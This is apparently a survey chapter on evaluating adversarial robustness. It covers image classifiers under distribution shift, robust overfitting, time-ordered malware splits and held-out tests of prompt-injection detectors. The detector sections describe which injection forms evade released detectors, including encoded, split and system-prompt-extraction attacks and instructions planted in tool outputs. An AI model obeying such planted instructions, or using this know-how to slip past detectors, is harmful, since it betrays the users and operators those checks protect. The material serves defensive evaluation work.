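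Scaling by 0.9 shrinks every difference between ink and background by a tenth, so an unchanged limit of 0.3 gives the attacker relatively more room. The stricter limit of 0.27 removes that extra room. Reporting only the 75.2% success rate at 0.3 exaggerates the effect of the contrast change itself, since most of the rise disappears at 0.27, where success is 15.2%. But the lower figure alone leaves out what an attacker can do within the limit the defense was built for. When the shift of 0.05 is added, the choice of limit matters much less, with success at 93.7% for 0.3 and 82.5% for 0.27.

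Results on Fashion-MNIST were similar. With α = 0.9 and β = 0.05, attack success rose from 6.4% to 62.6%, or to 56.0% under the stricter limit, while accuracy stayed at 86%. The same change raised attack success from 2.2% to 86.4% on an MNIST network trained with a certified defense.

Distance from the training data is less clearly the cause. Zhang and colleagues computed D for the altered images, using α = 0.7 for MNIST and α = 0.9 for Fashion-MNIST with no shift, and the distances were too close to those of the original images to detect the change reliably. So although D separates weak from strong images within the test set, it would not have identified the altered images as a problem.

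The table suggests a simpler explanation for MNIST. The attack limit plus the background value is the brightest gray an attacker can put into the background. Across the 13 results, attack success never falls as this sum rises. It is 9.7% at 0.30, 52.3% at 0.34, 82.5% at 0.37 and 99.95% at 0.51. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) points to evidence that adversarially trained MNIST networks learn thresholding filters, which ignore pixel values below some level. A filter set at about 0.3 would erase anything an attacker adds to a black background within the limit, but would let part of it through if the background were gray. The network probably learned a defense that depends on backgrounds being black.

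The sum also supports the defender's main objection. Every altered background can end up more than 0.3 from the original test image, and the defense was never meant to cover changes larger than 0.3. Zhang and colleagues concede that their attack is outside the threat model, but answer that a slightly grayer digit is also a natural image, so the defense should hold within 0.3 of it too. Whether that is fair depends on where the network will be used. If a bank's scanners produce gray backgrounds, the altered images are the ones its network will receive, and the score on black backgrounds is irrelevant. The experiment matters little for a service that first converts every image to pure black and white.

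Distance between whole datasets has not reliably predicted a loss of robustness either. In *Generalizability of Adversarial Robustness Under Distribution Shifts*, Alhamoud, Hammoud and colleagues (2022) trained robust models on several visual domains and tested them on an unseen one. Robustness did carry over, a better result than in the contrast experiment. But the amount that carried over did not correlate well with visual similarity, measured by the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), a standard score for how different two image collections look.

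### Adding the missing inputs to the training set

A developer who expects gray backgrounds can augment the training data with them. Zhang and colleagues accept that augmentation may remove some blind spots, though nobody can list every possible variation in advance. *Augmenting Model Robustness with Transformation-Invariant Attacks* (2019) found that using augmentation to make a model insensitive to transformations did not improve its robustness. Training against attacks that still work after the image has changed did improve it. The training procedure therefore has to attack the gray-background images as well as show them to the model with their correct labels.

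Augmentation also tends to make a model robust only to the kinds of changes it includes. In *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025) trained a ResNet-50, a common image classifier, with semi-transparent geometric patterns laid over half of the training images. The model's robustness extended to patterns with a different structure but not to patterns in new colors.

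Retraining on the new kind of data doesn't restore the old score, either. Ding and colleagues altered MNIST and CIFAR-10 in ways that left the content recognizable, then trained and tested networks on the same altered version. Normally trained networks were about equally accurate on every version, but the robust accuracy of adversarially trained networks varied widely. A related experiment used a defense that certifies an upper limit on the share of test images open to attack. That limit was 37.7% on the original MNIST digits and 3.0% when every pixel was rounded to black or white. On CIFAR-10, changing gamma, the setting that brightens or darkens midtones, was enough to alter robust accuracy. Two cameras could therefore produce datasets on which the same training procedure gives equally accurate models with different robustness, so a developer who changes cameras needs to measure robustness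 again.

### Why robustness takes more data than accuracy

Schmidt and colleagues proved the difference in data needs for one case. Points labeled y = +1 scatter around a center θ in d dimensions, and points labeled y = −1 scatter around −θ. The coordinates of θ are about 1 in size, and the noise in each coordinate has a standard deviation proportional to $d^{1/4}$. In high dimensions, each coordinate is therefore very weak evidence of a point's label, but there are many coordinates.

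One labeled example (x, y) is enough to learn a classifier whose error is, with high probability, at most 1%. The classifier uses w = yx as its weights and labels a new point x′ by the sign of the weighted sum $w \cdot x'$. Most of w is noise, but this noise is unrelated to the noise in x′, so their products largely cancel when summed over many coordinates.

An attacker prevents the cancellation. By moving each coordinate by ε against the sign of its weight, they lower the score by ε times the sum of the absolute weights, and in high dimensions noise makes up most of that sum. The developer's remedy is to average n examples, which shrinks the noise in w by a factor of $\sqrt{n}$. Schmidt and colleagues proved that the number of examples needed for a low robust error satisfies

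$$\frac{c}{\log d} \;\leq\; \frac{n}{\varepsilon^2\sqrt{d}} \;\leq\; c'$$

where c and c′ are constants. For a fixed ε, the requirement grows roughly with $\sqrt{d}$, which is about 55 for a space as large as that of CIFAR-10 images. The constants are unspecified, so 55 is a rate of growth and not a number of examples. The lower bound holds for every learning algorithm, however much computing power it has, so in this setting a cleverer training method can't make up for missing data.

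In a second model, every coordinate is exactly −1 or +1, so rounding each coordinate undoes any change smaller than 1, and a single example is again enough for robustness. MNIST is close to that case. Schmidt and colleagues added a thresholding layer to an MNIST network and got nearly state-of-the-art robustness for ε = 0.1, but the same approach made no real difference on CIFAR-10. When they trained on subsets of different sizes from SVHN, a set of more than 600,000 house-number photographs, ordinary accuracy leveled off with far fewer images than robust accuracy did.

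### Robust overfitting

A network trained on too little data can become robust on its training images without becoming robust on others. In experiments by Schmidt and colleagues, a CIFAR-10 network under attack correctly classified almost all of its training images but only 47% of the test images.

Longer training makes this worse. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, found that robust test accuracy can fall as adversarial training continues, whereas in ordinary deep learning, test accuracy usually improves or holds steady even after the network has memorized its training data. On CIFAR-10, the robust test error (100% minus robust accuracy) fell to 43.2% shortly after the first cut in the learning rate, then rose to 51.4% by the end of training, while the loss on attacked training images kept falling. On ImageNet, with a limit of 4/255, continued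 training raised the error from 62.7% to 85.5%. Larger networks did better overall but had the same problem.

The remedy is to stop training early, using a validation set to decide when. Rice and colleagues set aside 1,000 training images for this and picked the saved version of the model with the lowest robust error on them. For a smaller network, that version had a robust test error of 46.9%, only 0.2 percentage points higher than the version they would have picked using the test set. With early stopping, plain PGD training matched almost all the newer methods published by then. Of the other remedies they tried, only adding 500,000 images labeled by an ordinary classifier improved significantly on early stopping.

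### Synthetic data and the state of image robustness

Developers now get most of the extra data from image generators. *Stylized Synthetic Augmentation further improves Corruption Robustness* (2025) notes that all the top adversarially robust models on RobustBench, a public leaderboard, use generated images. The leaderboard's best models for ordinary corruptions such as blur and noise rely instead on hand-written transformation rules.

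Huang, Chen and Lin (2026), in *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training*, compared CIFAR-10 networks trained with different amounts of synthetic data. The images came from a diffusion model, a generator that learns to turn noise into pictures. Huang and colleagues also had the classifier imitate the diffusion model's internal features during training. These are robust accuracies at 8/255 under AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks:

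| Synthetic images | Network | Adversarial training | With diffusion features |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | WideResNet-34-10 | 55.3% | 57.7% |
| 1 million | WideResNet-28-10 | 63.4% | 64.1% |
| 20 million | WideResNet-28-10 | 67.3% | 67.9% |
| 50 million | ViT-B/2 | 71.3% | 72.0% |

The extra images account for much of the increase, but not all of it, because the architecture and the length of training also change between rows. On ImageNet, the best combination reached 56.4% at 4/255. The generator here needs no real images beyond the classifier's own training set. It can interpolate between those images, which helps with the shortage that Schmidt and colleagues describe, but it is poorly suited to finding kinds of input that the training set lacks.

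Scaling up current training methods will bring slow progress. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) trained a network on 500 million samples and reached 73.7% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. From many smaller training runs, they predicted that robust accuracy will level off near 90%, and that reaching that level would take about $10^{30}$ arithmetic operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading processors of the time. Three members of the team then tried to label the 2,629 attacked images that fooled the network. If people would label all the other images correctly, human accuracy would also be about 90%. The team judged that 727 of the images no longer showed what their label said, so part of the missing 10% is a fault in the test. Without those images, the network's score rises to 79.5%. The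 panel was small and drawn from the team itself, but the result casts doubt on the assumption that a change of 8 levels always leaves the label correct, at least for images as small as these.

Collecting more real images also improves robustness only modestly. Zimmerli and colleagues tested 36 vision models on masks, corruptions, style changes and other visible alterations. The models' training sets ranged from 1.2 million to 22 billion images, and average attack success fell by about 3.2 percentage points for every tenfold increase in data. Their fitted line falls from about 36% for the smallest training set to 23% for the largest. This may overstate the effect of data, because models trained on more data also tended to be larger. DINOv2-G, which was trained on a curated collection, had the lowest average attack success, at 10.3%. Two models trained on roughly 155 times as much data from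 the web did almost as well.

As of July 2026, the most robust CIFAR-10 model on RobustBench had a robust accuracy of 75.28% and a clean accuracy of 93.6%, according to *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026). An attack that changes each pixel by at most 8 levels therefore succeeds on about one in five of the images this model classifies correctly. The best normally trained model classifies 99.5% of clean images correctly. Across the 186 robust models that Bunzel examined, clean accuracy was on average 7.7 points below the best normal model's on the easiest benchmark and 29.5 points below on the hardest. Part of that gap comes from older or weaker architectures. Where the normal accuracy of the same architecture was known, the average gap was 4 to 14 points.

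### A coverage check

A developer with a trained model, its training set and some inputs from actual use can run the following check in a few days. It can reveal gaps in coverage, but it can also miss some, since the distances barely changed in the contrast experiment.

1. Collect several hundred recent inputs from the place where the model will run, without picking them by hand. Remove test images that nearly duplicate training images.
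2. Compute D with k = 5 for the test images and the collected inputs, using features from the model itself and from a separately trained network. Have someone look at the farthest inputs, because some will be junk and others may belong to a type that the training set lacks.
3. Split the test set into equal groups by distance, and report accuracy and attack success for each group under the same attack and limit. With 500 correctly classified images in a group, one standard deviation of the success rate is at most 2.2 points.
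4. Reweight the results to match actual use. Suppose attacks succeed on 30% of the nearer half of the test set and 60% of the farther half, for an average of 45%. If 80% of the collected inputs are as far away as the farther half, the better estimate is 0.2 × 30% + 0.8 × 60% = 54%.
5. Apply the harmless changes that the setting produces, such as lower contrast, a gray background or stronger compression. Measure accuracy first and then attack success, under both the original limit and one scaled to the new contrast.
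6. Where a group or a change does badly, add real examples of it, attack them during training, and choose the stopping point on a validation set that includes them. Then repeat steps 3 to 5 on images that played no part in the retraining.

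## Splitting the data so that whole attack types are held out

A coverage check looks for natural inputs that the training data lacks, but attacks need a different check because collections of them contain many near-copies. Someone who finds a trick that works on a language model reuses it with many different requests, and researchers often build datasets by filling in the same few templates. A random split puts some of these copies in the training set and others in the test set, so the score mostly measures how well a detector recognizes attacks like those in its training data. To learn how it handles a new kind of attack, a developer has to keep every example of that kind out of training.

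### Time-ordered splits in malware detection

Malware researchers met this problem early, because malicious programs come in families of close variants. Cross-validation usually puts at least one member of every family into the training set, but a deployed detector keeps encountering families that didn't exist when it was trained. A paper in *Proceedings of the IJCAI 2017 Workshop* (2017) argued that developers should instead train on samples from before a chosen date and test on samples from after it.

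Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues (2018), in *TESSERACT*, measured how much splitting the data by date lowers the scores of Android malware classifiers. They collected 129,728 apps from 2014 to 2016, about 10% of them malware, and tested two published classifiers, DREBIN and MaMaDroid. They scored the classifiers by F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flagged apps that are malware) and recall (the share of malware that the classifier flags). In cross-validation, DREBIN scored 0.91 and MaMaDroid 0.83. When the classifiers were trained on apps from 2014 and tested on apps from the next two years, their scores fell to 0.58 and 0.32.

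They proposed three rules for a realistic test, and credited the first to earlier work by Allix and colleagues and by Miller and colleagues:

1. Every training example is older than every test example.
2. Within each test period, the malware and the harmless apps date from the same time.
3. The share of malware in the test set matches the share in actual use.

Breaking the second rule raised MaMaDroid's score from 0.32 to 0.65, probably because a classifier can then succeed by telling old apps from new ones. The third rule affects F1 even more. A version of MaMaDroid trained on data that was 90% malware scored 0.30 when malware made up 10% of the test set and 0.96 when it made up 90%.

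To describe how a classifier ages, Pendlebury and colleagues average its score over time. If $s_k$ is the score in month k and there are N months, their measure, the area under time (AUT), counts the first and last months half:

$$\mathrm{AUT} = \frac{\tfrac{1}{2}s_1 + s_2 + \dots + s_{N-1} + \tfrac{1}{2}s_N}{N-1}$$

Monthly scores of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5 average 0.7. Over 24 months, a deep learning classifier averaged 0.64 and DREBIN 0.58, although DREBIN was better for the first few months. The better choice therefore depends on how soon the developer can retrain. *TESSERACT* (2024), the extended version of the study, found that classifiers could still perform unevenly over time even with retraining.

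*A Survey of Machine Learning Methods and Challenges for Windows Malware Classification* (2020) describes a test on Windows programs in which splitting by time also cut the detection rate, from 95.2% to 67.7% at a fixed false-positive rate of 0.1%. The survey warns that malware authors can easily change the compile date stored in a program, so a split based on that date may put programs in the wrong order.

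According to *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025), most datasets of jailbreaks (prompts that get a language model to ignore its safety rules) have no timestamps. Its own benchmark has 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless queries from February to December 2023. Many of the jailbreaks come from archived snapshots of a website that listed new ones. When a dataset has no dates, a developer can still hold out attack types or sources.

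### Building a grouped split

For image models, testers can apply ready-made suites of attacks to an existing test set. Text attacks usually come from collections, which the following procedure divides into groups.

1. Record the attack family, source, template and date of every example, as far as anyone knows them.
2. Choose the grouping that fits the claim. Holding out a family tests a new technique, holding out a source tests a new style of data, and a cutoff date tests whatever came next. These need separate splits, because two examples from different families can still share a template.
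3. Keep the whole group out of training. Add harmless test inputs that look like the held-out attacks, such as encoded text that contains nothing malicious.
4. Search for near-duplicates across the split and remove them. A first pass can ignore capitals and spacing and compare the opening characters. A second can compare embeddings, lists of numbers that are close together for texts with similar meanings.
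5. Decide which false-positive rate the service can afford and set the detector's threshold on harmless inputs that are not in the test set. With 400 such inputs, a 1% threshold depends on the four with the highest scores, so a few thousand are much better.
6. Make every other choice, including when to stop training, without looking at the held-out group. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (2020) calls it data snooping when a model learns from data that would not be available in practice.
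7. Repeat this for each group. Report the detection rate and the false-positive rate for each one separately, next to the score of a trivial rule such as flagging everything.

Once a developer has used a held-out group to improve the detector, that group is no longer unseen, and the next test needs a new group.

### One classifier under two splits

*Prompt Injection Detection using DeBERTa-v3* (Akhi, 2026) tests the same classifier with both kinds of split. The data are 5,441 synthetic prompts. In most of them, an application gives a language model a task, such as summarizing, followed by a quoted document. Akhi inserted one instruction inside or after the document and labeled the prompt by the instruction's purpose. A request to reveal the application's hidden instructions is malicious in either place, while a note asking a human reader to correct a due date is harmless. A rule based on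 position alone is therefore right only 54.4% of the time. The dataset also has harmless prompts with typical attack words, such as a question about ignoring whitespace in a programming language.

Akhi set aside a random 10% of the training pool for the first test. The second test set included three attack types that were not in the training data: 300 disguised prompts, which hide the attack in an encoding or reversed text; 180 split prompts, which cut the instruction in two and have the model rejoin it; and 8 attacks in other languages.

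| Test | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Random split | 100.0% |
| Three attack types held out | 75.5% ± 3.3 |
| Always answering "malicious", same held-out test set | 66.0% |

The ± figure is the standard deviation over three training runs. The classifier's F1 score was 77.9%, slightly below the 79.5% for the rule that calls everything malicious.

Shared templates help explain the perfect score. In the random split, 70.1% of the test prompts began with the same 50 characters as some training prompt, and every attack type in the test set was also in the training set, so a classifier could have scored perfectly by memorizing the templates.

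The 75.5% is an average of very different results. In a repeat of the experiment, the classifier caught all the attacks of the two types it had trained on, but 88.1% of the split attacks and only 18.2% of the disguised ones. Disguised attacks made up about nine in ten of those it missed, so the average depends heavily on how many disguised attacks are in the test set. With 100 disguised attacks instead of 300, the same classifier would have scored about 86%.

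Besides new attack types, the held-out split has new documents, attack wording and harmless instructions, any of which could have lowered the score. In the results by category, the classifier caught every attack of the familiar types in new documents, so the new documents and wording didn't cause the missed attacks. The new harmless instructions did cause false alarms, with the classifier flagging about a fifth of those inside documents.

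Akhi then varied one factor at a time. Training on a quarter of the data gave 76.2%, about the same as training on all of it. Smaller versions of the model scored 80.4% and 73.2%, but with standard deviations above 10 points, so the effect of model size remains unclear. Adding 24 disguised and split attacks to the training set raised accuracy from 66.7% to 96.5% on a subset with only those two attack types and the harmless prompts. Since the other differences between training and test data remained, a lack of examples must have caused most of the misses. The improvement also held for test attacks that shared no encoding, opening phrase or other template part with the added examples.

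But the classifier had not learned to recognize malicious intent. Akhi wrote 200 more prompts with encodings and ways of splitting that the dataset didn't contain, half of them with a harmless instruction:

| Type of prompt | Correct before | Correct after adding 24 attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Disguised, malicious | 23.3% | 96.0% |
| Disguised, harmless | 92.0% | 9.3% |
| Split, malicious | 96.0% | 100.0% |
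| Split, harmless | 76.7% | 35.3% |

After the 24 examples, the classifier treated almost any encoded text as an attack. Its accuracy on the disguised prompts as a whole fell from about 58% to 53%, close to chance. The 96.5% score did not reflect this because the subset had no harmless encoded text. The same omission inflated the held-out score of ProtectAI v2, a widely used detector, which was the highest at 93.6%. ProtectAI v2 caught every disguised attack but correctly passed only 12% of the harmless encoded prompts.

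A held-out test therefore needs harmless prompts that resemble attacks as much as it needs new attacks. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) uses two separate fixed test sets, one that mixes attacks with such prompts and a larger one without them.

### Holding out whole datasets

Akhi's prompts are synthetic and come from one author. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, worked with 18 public datasets, about 105,000 prompts in all, and trained linear probes on them. A linear probe is a simple classifier that reads the internal activations of a language model while the model processes a prompt. In leave-one-dataset-out evaluation, the developer trains on all the datasets except $D_i$, tests on $D_i$, and repeats this for each dataset:

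$$\mathrm{LODO}_i = \mathrm{Metric}\left(f_{\mathcal{D}\setminus D_i},\, D_i\right)$$

Fomin's main measure is AUC, the probability that a random malicious prompt gets a higher score than a random harmless one. For a probe on Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, AUC was 0.996 in cross-validation and 0.912 with whole datasets held out. This means the share of pairs in which the harmless prompt scored higher rose from 0.4% to 8.8%. Across four language models, AUC fell by 0.080 to 0.165.

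Six of the datasets have official test sets, which allow a direct comparison, although the two columns below use partly different samples:

| Dataset | Content | Accuracy, rest of dataset in training | Accuracy, dataset held out |
|---|---|---|---|
| mosscap | Attempts to extract a password | 99.5% | 79.4% |
| jayavibhav | Jailbreaks and hijacked instructions, half harmless | 94.5% | 69.1% |
| qualifire | Jailbreaks and role-play, mostly harmless | 95.8% | 77.8% |
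| enron | Ordinary business email | 99.2% | 82.6% |
| safeguard | Context manipulation, mostly harmless | 97.9% | 96.7% |
| deepset | Attempts to override instructions, mostly harmless | 80.2% | 77.7% |

Eleven of the 17 datasets in this evaluation (Fomin merged two) are entirely malicious or entirely harmless. A classifier can therefore label prompts from those eleven correctly just by recognizing which dataset they come from. A second classifier, trained only to identify the dataset, was right 96.6% of the time. Collecting malware and harmless apps from different years creates the same flaw.

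It can't be the whole explanation, though, because the gap was still 12.5 points in five datasets with a real mix of both classes. Fomin also found 14 features that predicted well only when certain datasets were in the training data, but removing them hardly changed the AUC. Seven standard methods for making a classifier less dependent on its data source changed accuracy by between −1.75 and +0.7 points, too little to close the gap.

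For most attack categories, accuracy was about the same whether one dataset or the whole category was held out. Accuracy on indirect injections was 62.3% with one dataset held out and 61.6% with the whole category held out. For jailbreaks the figures were 70.8% and 69.8%. Accuracy dropped sharply only for plainly harmful requests, from 71.1% to 44.6%, because the two datasets in that category are very similar. Datasets within a category could also be very different. The Llama probe caught 98.9% of the attacks in InjecAgent, which plants instructions in the output of software tools, but its accuracy was 63.1% on BIPIA, which hides them in emails, tables and code answers. With another language model, Qwen-3.5-2B, the probe caught none of the InjecAgent attacks.

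An attack category's label is therefore a poor guide to how well a detector will do on attacks in that category. To claim that a detector handles indirect injection in general, a developer needs to test it on several independent datasets of such attacks, holding out each in turn.

### Fifteen released detectors and their training data

People who download a detector can't choose its training data, but they can test it on benchmarks its developers may not have used. In *Passing the Test You Trained On*, Liu (2026) tested fifteen released prompt-injection detectors this way. Besides BIPIA, Liu used AgentDojo and τ-bench, which simulate an AI assistant using tools such as a calendar or a shop's database. Liu ran the tool calls that solve each task, without any language model, and recorded their outputs, which are harmless by construction. Liu then planted attacks in the data, ran the same calls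 again, and labeled an output as injected if it had changed.

Each detector got the threshold at which it flagged 1% of the harmless inputs in the benchmark. Choosing it on the test data favors the detectors, since a real user would have to set it beforehand. These are the shares of attacks that six of them caught:

| Detector | BIPIA | AgentDojo | τ-bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 95.1% | 2.1% | 52.7% |
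| Sheltron | 57.2% | 20.1% | 95.2% |
| Horizon-Labs | 37.7% | 82.2% | 100.0% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (larger version) | 10.4% | 69.4% | 57.9% |
| Prismor | 4.0% | 72.2% | 15.2% |
| Wolf Defender | 3.5% | 73.8% | 90.8% |

PIGuard did best on BIPIA but came thirteenth out of fifteen on AgentDojo. ProtectAI v2, the best detector on Akhi's held-out split, caught 0.5% of the AgentDojo attacks.

Liu compared the rankings with Kendall's τ, which is 1 if two rankings put every pair of detectors in the same order, −1 if they reverse every pair, and 0 if they agree on half the pairs. τ was 0.01 between BIPIA and AgentDojo, 0.28 between the two assistant benchmarks, and 0.31 between BIPIA and τ-bench, none significantly different from zero. With fifteen detectors, the test could miss a moderate correlation but is unlikely to miss a strong one.

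The detectors' rankings by false-positive rate were more consistent, with a Kendall's τ of 0.67 between AgentDojo and τ-bench at default thresholds. PIGuard flagged 29.5% of the harmless AgentDojo outputs, including the message "Password updated.", and would have interrupted about 60% of the tasks. A company can measure a detector's false-positive rate on its own tool outputs without having any attacks, so this is an easy first test.

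To explain the detection results, Liu searched the published training data of two detectors for text from the benchmarks. PIGuard's developers had trained it on 1,116 full BIPIA inputs, which contained 65 of the 75 text attacks in the half of BIPIA meant for training and 31% of its clean emails. For the 95.1% result, Liu used only attacks from the test half, none of which were in the training data. But both halves come from the same generator and appear in the same kinds of documents, so BIPIA was never an unseen attack type for PIGuard.

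The audit also allowed a comparison of seen and unseen attacks. PIGuard's training data had 53 of InjecAgent's 62 attack instructions, but only as short prompts. When Liu planted all 62 in τ-bench outputs, PIGuard caught 52.1% of the outputs with a seen attack and 55.8% of those with an unseen one. Training on an attack's wording didn't help when the surrounding text was of a new kind, though with only nine unseen attacks, the comparison could have missed a small advantage.

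Horizon-Labs had the opposite kind of training data, five public datasets of documents and tool outputs with instructions hidden in them. Liu found no attack text from any of the benchmarks in these datasets, yet Horizon-Labs was the best detector on both assistant benchmarks. Liu concludes that a detector works on inputs that have the same form as its training inputs. The evidence for this is good for PIGuard and Horizon-Labs but thin for the other detectors, whose developers haven't published enough data to check. Prompt Guard 2 fits the conclusion less well, because it caught more than half of the attacks on both assistant benchmarks even though its documentation mentions no training on tool outputs.

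An audit like this finds only exact copies, so it can show that a benchmark was in the training data but can't show that it wasn't. The study also uses only fixed attack texts. Someone who adapts attacks to a particular detector would get more of them through, and no held-out split simulates that.

### Carrying a threshold over to new attacks

In actual use, a detector keeps the threshold that its operator chose before the new attacks arrived. Biswas (2026), in *Confidently Wrong*, tested three released detectors in this way. The thresholds came from a dataset of direct injections, where each detector flagged 1% of the 399 harmless prompts, and stayed the same for every other test. The first four rows show the share of attacks each detector missed, and the last row shows its false positives:

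| Test set | ProtectAI v2 | Prompt Guard 2, larger | Prompt Guard 2, smaller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct injections | 54.8% | 53.2% | 83.7% |
| Jailbreaks | 13.6% | 1.0% | 8.3% |
| Scams and misinformation planted in documents | 65.0% | 21.7% | 90.0% |
| Planted instructions that change the output, such as "answer in code" | 69.3% | 69.3% | 96.7% |
| Harmless documents flagged | 39.7% | 14.5% | 2.7% |

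The false-positive rate didn't carry over any better than the detection rate. For ProtectAI v2, a threshold that flagged 1% of harmless short prompts flagged 39.7% of ordinary emails and tables. An operator who changes the kind of input therefore has to set the threshold again, which requires only harmless examples.

Biswas's main claim is that the detectors have near-total confidence when they miss an attack. If p is the detector's probability that an input is an attack, the average of 1 − p over the missed attacks was between 0.99 and 1.00 wherever there were enough misses to measure it. Much of this follows from the thresholds, which were between 0.004 and 0.028. A missed attack must score below the threshold, so the average could not have been lower than 0.97.

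The scores of all attacks, caught or missed, are better evidence. On the planted scams and misinformation, the larger Prompt Guard 2 gave the attacks an average probability of only about 9%, although it caught most of them because its threshold was very low. Its calibration error, the average gap between its scores and how often inputs were attacks, was only 0.062 across all 838 inputs, because just 60 of them were attacks. On the attacks alone, the error was 0.907. An operator should therefore not read a low score as a low risk, and should calculate calibration error separately for attacks.

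Biswas also gave the planted instructions to two small language models, and about four in ten worked. The two larger detectors had missed 53% to 68% of the instructions that worked, and the smallest had missed 97% to 98%. The attacks that the detectors missed were about as effective as the ones they caught.

### How different the held-out families are

Results for AdvGuard, which detects attempts to extract an application's hidden instructions over many queries, seem to contradict these findings. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (Nayan, Ji and colleagues, 2026) held out each of four attack families in turn. AdvGuard caught 99.98% of the unseen attacks on average, with no false alarms.

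The input to AdvGuard's classifier explains this result. AdvGuard links each query to the most similar earlier query in the same session and collects the linked queries into a group. The classifier receives only the strength of the links and the pattern they form, not the text. All four families are automated methods that send many variations of a query, so a held-out family has new wording but produces the same kind of repetition that the classifier was trained on.

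This can be a strength. If extracting hidden instructions nearly always takes many similar queries, as Nayan and colleagues argue, a repetition detector will also catch future tools. But the test doesn't cover attacks that work without many similar queries. Nayan and colleagues acknowledge that very short sessions and heavily varied wording may get past AdvGuard, and they exclude attackers who spread their queries over several accounts. Until a group has 30 queries, AdvGuard relies on a text classifier that caught only 69% of the attacks when tested alone.

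Other held-out results are also better when the attack families are more similar. In *BASIS* (2026), a probe trained on any one of six types of prompt injection perfectly ranked attacks above harmless prompts on the other five. The six types are different ways of introducing a planted instruction, such as telling the model to ignore its earlier instructions or pretending that its task is complete, and one is a combined attack. By contrast, *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes* (2026) tuned a detector's threshold on all but one attack family and tested it on the remaining one. Average F1 was only 0.45 to 0.49, and a rival method did about as well.

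A developer can measure how different the families are before relying on such a result. One way, used in *BASIS*, is to train on each family alone and test on each of the others. If the detector works for every combination, the families probably share something that makes them easy to detect. The developer can then find out what it is and look for an attack without it. Testing a crude rule, such as counting similar queries, helps with this. If the rule catches the held-out family as well as the full detector does, the test shows only that attacks in that family send many similar queries.

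The small number of families also limits the claim. AdvGuard's test had about 2,000 examples for each held-out family, but only four families. Even under the generous assumption that future families are random draws from the same population as these four, four successes without a failure are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a detector that fails on up to $1 - 0.05^{1/4}$, or 53%, of new families. This is the calculation behind the rule of three. Fifteen successes without a failure would still leave this bound at 18%, and more examples from the same families would not lower it.

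## Scoring a model against a suite of unseen attacks

Testers of image models can run new attacks on an ordinary test set, so they don't have to split a collection of attacks. Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) built a benchmark for this, ImageNet-UA, in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*. In 2023 Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues rewrote the paper under the same title, with more attacks and a different score. Both versions let developers train against any attack outside the suite.

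### An average over attackers

Robust accuracy describes a model under one stated attack. Kaufmann and colleagues define unseen robustness by averaging over attackers as well as images:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D,\; A\sim\mathcal{A}}\left[\min_{x' \in S_x^A} \mathbf{1}\left[f(x') = y\right]\right]$$

$A$ is an attacker drawn from a population $\mathcal{A}$, and $S_x^A$ is that attacker's perturbation set for image $x$. The inner bracket is 1 for a correct label and 0 for a wrong one, so the minimum is 0 if the model mislabels any version of the image in $S_x^A$. Each attacker finds the best version of their own attack, but the attacker is drawn at random. Nobody knows the real population of attackers, so the benchmark substitutes a short list of attacks with equal weights.

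### Turning snow into an attack

Each attack in the suite is a function A(x, δ) that draws some effect onto image x. The hidden variables δ control the details of the effect, and the limit ε applies to them instead of to the pixels:

$$S_x^{A,\varepsilon} = \left\{A(x,\delta) \;:\; \lVert\delta\rVert_p \leq \varepsilon\right\}$$

The functions are differentiable, so PGD can follow the gradient of the loss back through the drawing step to the hidden variables. At medium strength, the 2023 snow attack works like this:

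1. Make a grid of numbers that is zero almost everywhere. The few other entries are the hidden variables, one for each snowflake.
2. Run a filter over the grid that turns each entry into a flake, and lay the result over the photograph.
3. Give the snowy photograph to the model and compute how the loss changes with each entry.
4. Adjust the entries to raise the loss. If their ℓ2 norm (the square root of the sum of their squares) exceeds 15, shrink them back to the limit.
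5. Repeat steps 2 to 4, for 100 steps in all.

The wood attack overlays rings computed from concentric sine waves, $\sin\sqrt{u^2+v^2}$, and the hidden variables shift u and v. The fog attack adjusts the parameters of an algorithm that graphics programs use to draw fog. The JPEG attack changes the numbers that a compressed file stores in place of pixels.

Most of the drop in accuracy comes from optimizing the attack. In a test on 1,000 images, a normally trained ResNet-50 was 75.2% accurate on clean photographs, 74.8% with random snow and 3.1% with optimized snow. Kang and colleagues noticed that the optimized flakes can even be fainter than those in heavy random snow. Random search is a poor substitute for using the gradient. It left accuracy at 74.1% after 1,000 tries per image, while gradient search reduced it to 7.2%.

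Testing with random effects can also rank the wrong model higher. Without optimization, the normally trained ResNet-50 averaged 55.2% over the eight main effects, and one adversarially trained with an ℓ2 limit averaged 43.2%. With optimization, the normally trained model fell to 1.6% and the adversarially trained one to 13.9%.

All these scores assume a white-box attacker. Kaufmann and colleagues also computed attacks on a ResNet-50 and tested the resulting images on a small vision transformer, a different type of network. The transformer was 60.0% accurate, compared with 69.2% under random effects and 6.5% when the attacker computed gradients on the transformer itself. So an attacker who knows nothing about the model does much less damage than the benchmark scores suggest, although one who can send it many queries might do more.

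### The 2019 score

Some attacks are harder to resist than others, even for a model trained on them. The 2019 score corrects for this by dividing a model's accuracy by the adversarial training accuracy (ATA), which is the best accuracy that adversarial training on that very attack achieves at the same strength. For a model M and an attack A at six strengths, the score is

$$\mathrm{UAR}(A) = 100 \times \frac{\sum_{k=1}^{6}\mathrm{Acc}(A,\varepsilon_k,M)}{\sum_{k=1}^{6}\mathrm{ATA}(A,\varepsilon_k)}$$

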